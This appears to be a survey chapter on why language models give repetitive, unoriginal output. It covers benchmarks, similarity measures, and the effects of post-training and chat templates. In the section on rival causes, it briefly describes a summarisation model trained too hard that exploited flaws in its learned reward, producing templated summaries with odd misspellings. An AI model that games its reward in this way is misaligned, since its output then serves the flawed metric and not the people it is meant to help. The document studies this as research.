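### Asking people and models to revise their ideas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared people and models more directly by asking both to make their ideas more different. The task was to invent ten fitness products. The researchers had a model sort each idea by the fitness goal it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. These categories give 810 possible combinations, and a varied set of ideas covers many of them. The researchers avoided embeddings because these can rate ideas as similar when only their style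 is shared. For instance, embeddings rated a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope as far more similar than two pieces of human advice to eat fruit.

In the first experiment, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions entered their ideas one at a time. The people covered 208 combinations and the model covered 89. Within a single list, the model added new categories about as quickly as a person did. Its total was lower mainly because separate sessions tended to start with similar ideas. This tendency was stronger in the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. The first ideas from ten of its sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. The minimum is three, which would mean that all ten sessions opened with the same kind of product.

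In the second experiment, people and models first wrote ten short summaries and then revised them to be more different. To compare groups of equal size, Deng and colleagues counted the ideas of 83 respondents in each condition:

| Respondents | Combinations without revision | Combinations with revision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 |

Revision made GPT-4o's ideas much more varied, although they still covered fewer combinations than people's. People's ideas became slightly less varied, but that could be due to chance. Newer models followed the same pattern as GPT-4o. In groups of 99 sessions, revision raised the number of combinations from 68 to 144 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 63 to 135 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models exceeded the human figure only when each session also had its own persona, such as a retired politician.

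Deng and colleagues suggest that models can follow an instruction to check and revise their ideas more effectively than people, who find it hard to leave a line of thought once they have started it. That would fit both the jump in the *AlienBench* scores and the failure of similar instructions in many of the experiments on people. But the models had to make their ideas bolder and more distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from their own first version of it. A person could do that by replacing ten ideas with ten new ones that were no more varied as a set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that revision helps models, but weaker evidence that it would not help people.

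## Large samples of model output and how their originality is measured

Creativity tests rely on a few artificial tasks. Researchers have collected much larger samples to see what models produce when people ask for ordinary things such as poems, slogans or recommendations. They agree that models repeat themselves but disagree about how much, whether different models are converging on the same answers, and whether post-training makes text less original. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure repetition differently.

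### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton varied the wording of their poem requests so that no single wording could shape the results. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a prompt for each of the 3,720 combinations. Sixteen of those models then wrote poems for all 70,680 prompts. These 16 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the sample leaves out the strongest commercial systems.

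One of their measures of repetition is the Jaccard similarity of two poems, which uses only content words and ignores words such as "the" and "in":

J = number of words that appear in both poems / number of words that appear in either.

Two haiku about incarceration open with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". They have 12 and 10 content words, and share "cold", "walls" and "confine". Together they contain 19 different content words, so J = 3/19, or about 0.16. Most readers would probably find the poems more alike than that. The formula treats "stone" and "steel" as completely different, although both words play the same role in the same image.

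Matthews and Hamilton averaged this score over pairs of poems that one model had written on the same subject and in the same form. Haiku had the highest average, 0.159, and couplets the lowest, 0.082. Two poems by the same model shared more words than two poems by different models when the subject and form were the same, so the subject alone does not explain the overlap.

All the models overuse "light", and individual models also overuse other words. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "In twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% of its poems with "In the hush". Many models added titles although the prompts did not ask for them, and 1,219 poems by 11 models had the title "The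 Weight of Light".

Matthews and Hamilton still call the models lazy rather than incapable, because a model that could not produce an unusual rhyme would never have used one. Even the model with the narrowest range used 9,817 different rhyming pairs, counting only nearby rhymes, and the one with the widest used 20,077.

The inference is sound for single words and rhymes, but each model wrote about one poem per prompt, so a rhyme that is rare in the whole collection may be the usual choice for a rare subject. A model might rhyme "trowel" with "towel" in every poem about gardening and in no others. Showing that a model neglects good alternatives would require giving it the same prompt many times and finding unusual rhymes among the usual ones. Matthews and Hamilton also did not judge the quality of the poems, so they cannot tell how many of the rare choices were good.

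The comparison with human poets probably overstates how much more the models rely on common words. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of the words in each model's poems, compared with 25% in the human collection. But as a collection grows, it gains more rare words, so the top 1% includes more words and covers a larger share of the text. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, while the human collection has 1,442. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would give a fairer comparison.

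### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended questions from WildChat, a public set of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and chose 100 for the main experiment. More than 70 models answered each question 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main analysis covers 25 of these models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers measured repetition by the cosine similarity of embeddings, on which identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same question by two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising"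 and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but this is less surprising because both were Qwen models from the same developer.

Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that, on average, about eight different models had written them. If every model answered in a distinct way, the number would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. The models' answers therefore overlap a good deal, but each model's answers still have some recognisable features.

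Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Two random answers usually share neither topic nor vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same question look similar by comparison. A better comparison is a pair of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original experiment, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. By this stricter standard, the models still repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

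The best-known example from the original experiment also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, with the rest spread over many rarer comparisons. Jiang and colleagues now describe the groups as two visually prominent regions of the plot. The correction hardly makes the models look more original, since nine in ten answers used the same image. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this example makes the models look more repetitive than they usually are.

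Neither team compared the models with people who had answered the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

### Ten answers to one question

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models for ten independent answers to each of 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from WildChat. A program then sorted each set of ten into groups of answers that are equivalent for the user, and counted the groups.

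Variety is no use if the answers are bad, so the benchmark also has a utility score. An automatic judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one counts as 0. Later answers count for less, because users may stop reading:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × (u₁ + p·u₂ + p²·u₃ + … + p⁹·u₁₀).

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the ratings of the ten answers, and p is the chance that a user asks for another answer, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. A model has a utility of 8 if it gives ten different answers, each rated 8, but only about 1.8 if it gives one of those answers ten times.

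| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B had low utility, so some of its variety probably came from poor answers. Poor answers do not explain the result for Gemma 2 2B, which had the highest utility of all 20 models.

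The exact counts are less certain than the ranking. The sorting program agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. The public NoveltyBench leaderboard lists 3.88 distinct answers for GPT-4o and 2.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each exactly one more than in the paper, though the utility scores are the same. Anyone comparing a new model with the published results needs to know which count they are using.

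Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues collected human answers, from eight of their own researchers. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, each named a different car. All five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight researchers all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably vary even more. Still, a user may want repetition here. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one person asked the same question repeatedly will probably keep recommending the same car.

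### What newer models score

Most of the models in these two experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones seem to repeat themselves about as much. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on twelve metaphor topics, and the average similarity between answers by the same model was 0.805. That matches Jiang and colleagues' finding, although the prompts were different and a few of the 15 models were old.

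NoveltyBench results are harder to bring up to date. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) brings together scores from several creativity benchmarks. It includes NoveltyBench results for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but none for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Design Creativity Bench* (2026) tests more recent models on user interface design. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra met about 99% of the stated criteria, compared with 98% for the human reference. On an overall score that also covers originality and creative range, GPT-6 Astra was the best model with 65.5, while the human reference scored 92.3. This gap must come from lower originality or range, because the models met the criteria at least as well as the human reference. GPT-6 Astra ranked only 15th for creative range, but this barely lowered its overall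 score because originality carries nine times as much weight as range.

### Why the measures disagree

Researchers measure originality in four main ways, and these can give different verdicts on the same text. The difference is clearest when a poem uses a stock image in new words:

| Measure | What it compares the text with | Verdict on a stock image in new words |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | Training text or the web | Original |
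| Embedding similarity | Other answers, each taken as a whole | Usually a repetition |
| Expert judgement | What the expert has read | A stock image, if the expert recognises it |
| Feature scoring | Chosen features of a stated group of texts | A stock image, if the image is one of the features |

Embeddings can also make different answers look alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, give an example from Jiang and colleagues' data in which two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their overall similarity at only 2 out of 5. Over 90 such pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly with those ratings, at 0.61. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to human ratings of similarity in form,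 such as length and the use of lists.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended questions, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question by one model (D_same) and by two different models (D_different). They also calculated the distance between random answers from the whole collection (D_random), and combined the three:

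N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same).

N is 1 when answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. Embedding distances were 0.101 for the same model, 0.176 for different models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N was about 0.91. N was only 0.34 for BLEU, which measures exact overlap in wording, and 0.12 for the way answers open. Qiu and colleagues conclude that different models give answers with similar content but different wording.

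That conclusion is convincing for wording, but for meaning it depends on the same lenient comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so they are very far apart in meaning, and almost any two sensible answers to one question would produce a high N. The distances themselves look less dramatic, since answers by different models were 74% farther apart than answers by the same model. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures, and they report the distances beside it.

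Whether models appear to be converging depends on how their answers are compared. Patel and colleagues found that answers from different developers' models had moved closer together in embedding space. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. The newer models' answers are apparently similar overall but differ more in the specific points they make.

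The same analysis found clearer evidence that individual models are repeating themselves more. Of the 22 measures that changed reliably between 2024 and 2026, 17 showed a model's answers becoming more alike. Asking the same model again is therefore less likely to produce a different answer than it was in 2024, though another model might now provide one. These trends come from fairly small models, and Qiu and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

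### Does post-training make text more or less original?

Word-sequence measures come closest to testing whether a model has produced something absent from its training text. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, applied one to OLMo and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish their training data. The researchers split each output into overlapping runs of four, five or six words and measured originality as the share of runs that never appear in that data.

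Nonsense would score very well on that measure, so they also had GPT-4o rate the quality of each output, on a scale they converted to run from 0 to 1. They then combined the two numbers with the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are fairly high. Gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a novelty of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.5.

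The models completed simple children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry to instructions, and solved practical problems by using everyday objects in unusual ways. To see what post-training changes, Padmakumar and colleagues compared the base model OLMo 7B with the version its developers had trained further on instructions and preferences. With runs of five words, the results were:

| Task | Version | Originality | Quality | Novelty |
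|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Base | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Poetry | After post-training | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.594 |
| Stories | Base | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.477 |
| Stories | After post-training | 0.422 | 0.852 | 0.547 |
| Use of objects | Base | 0.520 | 0.458 | 0.434 |
| Use of objects | After post-training | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.560 |

Novelty is calculated for each output and then averaged, so it can be lower than a figure calculated from the averages in the other columns. It rose on every task, and most in poetry, where the model overtook the dataset's reference lines (0.363). On the practical problems, the model stayed well below the reference solutions, at 0.728.

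Padmakumar and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Creativity Index, found the reverse, with the index falling after models went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference tuning. Padmakumar and colleagues' measure also includes quality, but this does not explain the conflict, because originality alone also rose in their results. They suggest that the difference comes from the reference text. They searched the training data of the model that wrote each output, while Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text. A phrase that is common online but missing from a model's training data would count as original only under Padmakumar and colleagues' method.

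This is plausible, but Padmakumar and colleagues did not test it, and their finding comes from only one pair of small models. Neither result shows whether post-training makes a model's answers more alike.

*Death of the Novel(ty)?* (Saakyan et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection to word-sequence measures: an odd combination of words may be awkward rather than creative. When expert writers judged passages closely, they did not find most of the expressions with very unusual wording creative.

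Expert judgement avoids that mistake, but it is too slow and expensive for a million poems. Automatic judges are a doubtful substitute. Padmakumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's quality ratings correlated moderately with human ones (0.53 to 0.62), but they note that automatic ratings of creativity diverged from expert ratings in earlier research. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements and found that automatic judges agree less with people when answers are about equally good or when people disagree about them. These cases matter most for measuring originality, because a fresh answer and a familiar one may be equally good.

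Feature scoring is meant to measure ideas directly, as Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen did with the bodies of alien creatures. *GENIE* (2026) extends the approach to creative writing. It uses language models to find the features relevant to a prompt, such as story elements, and measures how unusual an output's features are within a stated group of texts. In tests, the score changed when the researchers altered a feature and stayed nearly the same when they only paraphrased the text. Many existing measures of creativity and diversity failed such tests because their scores changed with wording or irrelevant properties. Feature scoring therefore best suits a user who wants a new idea and not just new phrasing. But its results depend on which features the system looks for and how reliably a model identifies them.

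### What the samples show about requests for novelty

Most of these samples cannot show whether models comply with a request for novelty, because the prompts did not include one. Jiang and colleagues used everyday questions, and Qiu and colleagues removed instructions about style from their prompts. Their results describe what models write by default. For example, a model that responds to "Write a metaphor about time" by comparing time to a river has followed the instruction.

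The poems are a partial exception, because Matthews and Hamilton told the models that wrote the prompts to request an "original poem", and at least the prompt behind the two haiku did so. The stock openings and overused words therefore appeared even though at least some prompts asked for originality. But no matching prompts left out the word "original", so it is impossible to tell whether the word helped. Matthews and Hamilton advise people who want diverse content to ask for unique content, but the poems suggest that adding a single word will not be enough.

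Zhang and colleagues compared requests with and without an instruction to be novel. They told Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro to be "a producer of unique answers" and to give each user a novel one. This increased the number of distinct answers only slightly. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked far better, and all three models then roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' answers. The models could evidently produce other acceptable answers, but the general instruction did not specify which answers to avoid. The answers were mostly short, and the same method helped much less with whole stories in Thennal D K and Hatzel's experiments.

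Padmakumar and colleagues tried a more detailed request, giving the post-trained OLMo model their definition of novelty and asking it to reason before answering. They separately tested denial prompting, in which GPT-4o lists the main concepts in an answer and the next prompt forbids them. Both methods made the wording of stories and poetry slightly more original but somewhat reduced quality, so novelty improved only a little. On the practical problems, both made the results worse. The detailed request lowered originality from 0.559 to 0.524 and quality from 0.620 to 0.548. The difference between the base model and its post-trained version was much larger than the effect of any prompt, though a small model from 2024 may be unusually bad at following complicated instructions.

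A request for a random name shows how such instructions can fail. For the essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for a random male or female name 37,500 times in total. With the plainest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered Marcus all 100 times.

About half of the prompts instead asked the model to imagine all the names from every culture and period and to choose one with equal probability. Across the five models, this more than doubled the number of different names. To measure how evenly a model spreads its choices, Smith used Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that use name i. An entropy of H is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2ᴴ names. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, these prompts lowered entropy from 3.9 to 3.1, or from about 15 equally likely names to about 9. The model moved away from common English names such as James and Emma,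 but settled on a few that suggest cultural variety, such as Hiroshi and Amara. In one set of 105 requests for a female name, it chose Amara every time.

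## How training makes the typical answer more probable

Text prediction by itself makes the common answer the most likely one. Suppose a share pᵢ of the training texts continue a passage with token i, and the model gives that token a probability of qᵢ. Pretraining lowers the average loss

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. If half of all metaphors about time in the training text involved a river, 30% a thief and 20% a healer, a perfectly trained base model would give the three the same shares. A thousand samples from it would then vary as much as the texts it learned from. Text prediction can therefore explain why the river comes first, but not why it appears in nine answers out of ten if human writers use it less often than that.

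### What the word "original" selects

A request for originality changes which texts the model has to match. A base model continues the request with the kind of text that usually follows such requests, or that people usually describe as original. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

P(story | "original") ∝ P(story) × P("original" | story).

A request for originality can have its own typical answer. In an invented example, three plots make up 50%, 30% and 20% of stories. People call 10% of the stories with either of the two more common plots original, and 20% of those with the rarest plot. Asking for an original story would then change the shares to 42%, 25% and 33%, so the rarest plot would gain but the most common would still lead. If people called almost only stories with the rarest plot original, that plot would lead instead, and most users who asked for originality would get it.

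This is an argument rather than an experimental result. A direct test would collect the texts that follow requests for originality in a training corpus and compare them with a model's answers. The nearest evidence comes from requests for random numbers. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early forum report on repetitive output, describes asking two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A post-trained model, text-davinci-002, usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, and gave its top choice a probability between 10% and 70%. Explicitly asking for randomness made both models' answers more random, but a favourite remained, and a completely different prompt often gave text-davinci-002 a different favourite. Similarly, in Smith's experiment with names, a request to draw on every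 culture replaced one favourite, James, with another, Hiroshi.

A request can still change a model's answers a lot, as the prompts in *AlienBench* did when they explicitly asked for something different from Earth animals. The argument implies only that the new answers will cluster around a different typical answer, and they may cluster as tightly as the old ones did.

### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the odds

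Preference tuning can make a typical answer more dominant than it was in the training text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, derive this from the typicality bias of raters. (This is a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench.) They assume that the reward for an answer y has two parts:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y).

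Here π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer y, which measures how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

Preference tuning looks for a new set of probabilities, π, that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

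The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)], measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β).

The last step is to put the two-part reward into this solution. Since exp(α log π₀(y) / β) equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

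Any typicality bias makes γ larger than 1. Among answers of equal quality, the quality term cancels, so each answer's probability after training is proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power γ. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, these become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives the trained model's probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

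| Power γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two users get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 64% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 91% |

No rater in this example thinks joke A is funnier. Familiarity only breaks the tie, but training then makes joke A more likely for every user. The effect is like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

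The same formula shows what a request for originality has to overcome. Raters who notice that the user asked for something original may score an unusual answer higher, which raises its quality term. For an unusual answer b to become as likely as a typical answer a, the advantage must reach

quality(b) − quality(a) = (α + β) × log [π₀(a) / π₀(b)].

When α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3, and joke C needs an advantage of about 0.27 to become as probable as joke A. The required advantage is larger for rarer answers and stronger biases.

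### Evidence for the bias in raters' choices

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability per token tended to be rated more helpful.

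Being one standard deviation more typical than the competing response raised a response's odds of winning by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. It was slightly smaller, 0.46 to 0.49, when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

The researchers also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. These results are weaker evidence because the comparison did not hold quality fixed, and a better answer may be more probable because it is better written. The lowest figures came from summaries that people had rated. The ratings in another dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so human psychology cannot be the direct cause of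 the pattern there.

The HelpSteer result has a similar weakness, since two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or completeness. It also provides little direct evidence about jokes and stories, where correctness hardly applies.

A larger problem is that the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, while α was measured using the average per token. The measured α must therefore be divided by the length of the answer. For a joke of 20 tokens and a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a power of 1 + 0.57 / (20 × 0.1), or about 1.3. The three jokes would then have probabilities of about 55%, 28% and 17%, a mild change. For a story of 500 tokens, the power would be barely above 1. A smaller β would strengthen the effect. The derivation establishes the direction of the change, and the data make a bias in that direction likely, but together they don't show that typicality bias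 is strong enough to produce one joke over and over.

The derivation also makes the simplifying assumptions that training reaches the best solution exactly and that preference tuning starts from the base model, although developers normally do supervised fine-tuning first. Because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, an answer can become dominant in this way only if it was already the most likely of the equally good ones.

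### Which stage removes the variety

The search for the responsible training stage began with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which mistakenly attributed the behaviour of text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to the question. Even after the researcher changed words in the middle of the reply, the text often returned to the same closing sentence. The post now opens with a correction, because its author learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

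A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It repeats the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more random than the other two.

This result doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause either. The test measured the model's uncertainty about a single number, and a commenter objected that a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story the same way. The commenter's example was a model that OpenAI had trained to write positive text, whose stories kept ending in wedding parties. The follow-up also notes that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 showed less uncertainty after RLHF.

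Later studies compared the stages of training more systematically. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, both for a single prompt and across prompts. West and Potts, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), found more variety in base models than in aligned ones. Liu, whose work Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise, found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

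Other models lost much of their variety earlier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented model. The base model scored 45.4 on their scale, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8, and the model after DPO 10.8. Typicality bias in preference data could explain the last drop, but about 70% of the loss happened before preference tuning began.

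The most detailed comparison suggests an explanation for these conflicting results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. Two branches of this model family, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages of post-training but with different data. A third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the average change in embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

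| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

For the Think branch, the developers fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the variety disappeared at this stage, leaving little for preference tuning to remove. The Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the lost variety when it was trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Preference tuning then removed it again. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where the loss occurs. The evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the data because the two branches also had different starting points.

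On story prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 2.6. An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues could check this only on tasks with verifiable answers. When they compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

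The Think model's stories were much more alike in meaning than the base model's, even though their wording was far more varied. A reader comparing two of them might notice the different phrasing before the shared plot.

### The chat format as a trigger

The same trained model can give more or less varied answers depending on how the software formats the request. Chat software normally surrounds a user's message with markers that show who is speaking and where the assistant's reply should start. Post-training uses this format, called a chat template, throughout. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five small post-trained models on nine tasks, once with the full template and once with only the instruction.

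The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, it doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B's completions, from 0.19 to 0.38. The researchers also asked a model 1,024 times for "a random news" item. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced headlines about sport, health and politics. Both prompts included the word "random", so the template evidently weakened its effect.

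Yun and colleagues also replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Output became somewhat more varied, but was still much less varied than with no format. The effect also appeared in a version of Tulu 3 8B that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so it does not depend on preference tuning.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar result for metaphors about time. With the template, the answers of fourteen models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

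These findings support the idea that a request selects a distribution of texts. The template in effect indicates that a chatbot's reply comes next, and the model produces what such replies usually contain. The other answers must still have some probability, since removing a few markers brings them out. But embedding distance also rises when a model's output goes off task, so some of the extra variety may be useless to someone who wants a good story.

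Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which barely affected variety apart from a small increase for stories. They take this as evidence that the loss of variety comes from the trained weights and that changes at the time of use alone cannot repair it. The experiment supports that conclusion for turning off reasoning, but the template results show that other changes at the time of use can affect variety considerably.

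### Where Elias comes from

The stock lighthouse story is a good test of these explanations, because its elements are not typical of human writing. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models they studied, for the 11 words that mark such stories. The words were about as rare in the web text used for pretraining as in published novels. They were more common in the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, where Elias appeared 53 times per million words and Elara 108 times. But the generated stories used Elias about 46 times as often as the post-training stories did, and Elara about 11 times as often.

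Only 3,053 of the post-training stories, or just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words, compared with nearly nine in ten of the generated stories. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Stage of post-training | Stories in the data | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

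Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a very large influence when a powerful training method amplifies it. Most of the other stories came from WildChat, and many were fan fiction about existing characters or contained adult content. The researchers speculate, but did not test, that training steers models away from both, which would leave the harmless lighthouse keeper as one of the few safe choices.

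A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap. Many WildChat users asked for stories about particular characters, whereas the experiment used bare requests such as "Write a story." The 4% figure covers all kinds of story requests, but the argument about conditional distributions depends on how often Elias and lighthouses appear in replies to bare ones. If bare requests in the training data usually led to lighthouse stories, the model would need much less amplification to produce them.

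Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur in the training data, but did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether Elias disappeared. They also had no access to the training data of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

### Rival causes

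Typicality bias explains why models compare time to a river better than it explains why they name characters Elias. Raters could plausibly favour such a familiar metaphor, and tuning could then sharpen a preference that the base model already had. The name Elias is rare in the web text that the base model learned from, so an earlier stage of training would have to make it a leading choice in an assistant's stories before sharpening could produce it.

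Errors in the reward model are a separate cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes summaries by an OpenAI model that was trained too hard against a learned reward. The summaries follow one template and share misspellings such as "postponees". No rater finds "postponees" familiar, so the training must have exploited a flaw in the reward. Better reward models could remove such flaws, but not typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their preference for conventional text, and that collecting more ratings of the same kind will not help.

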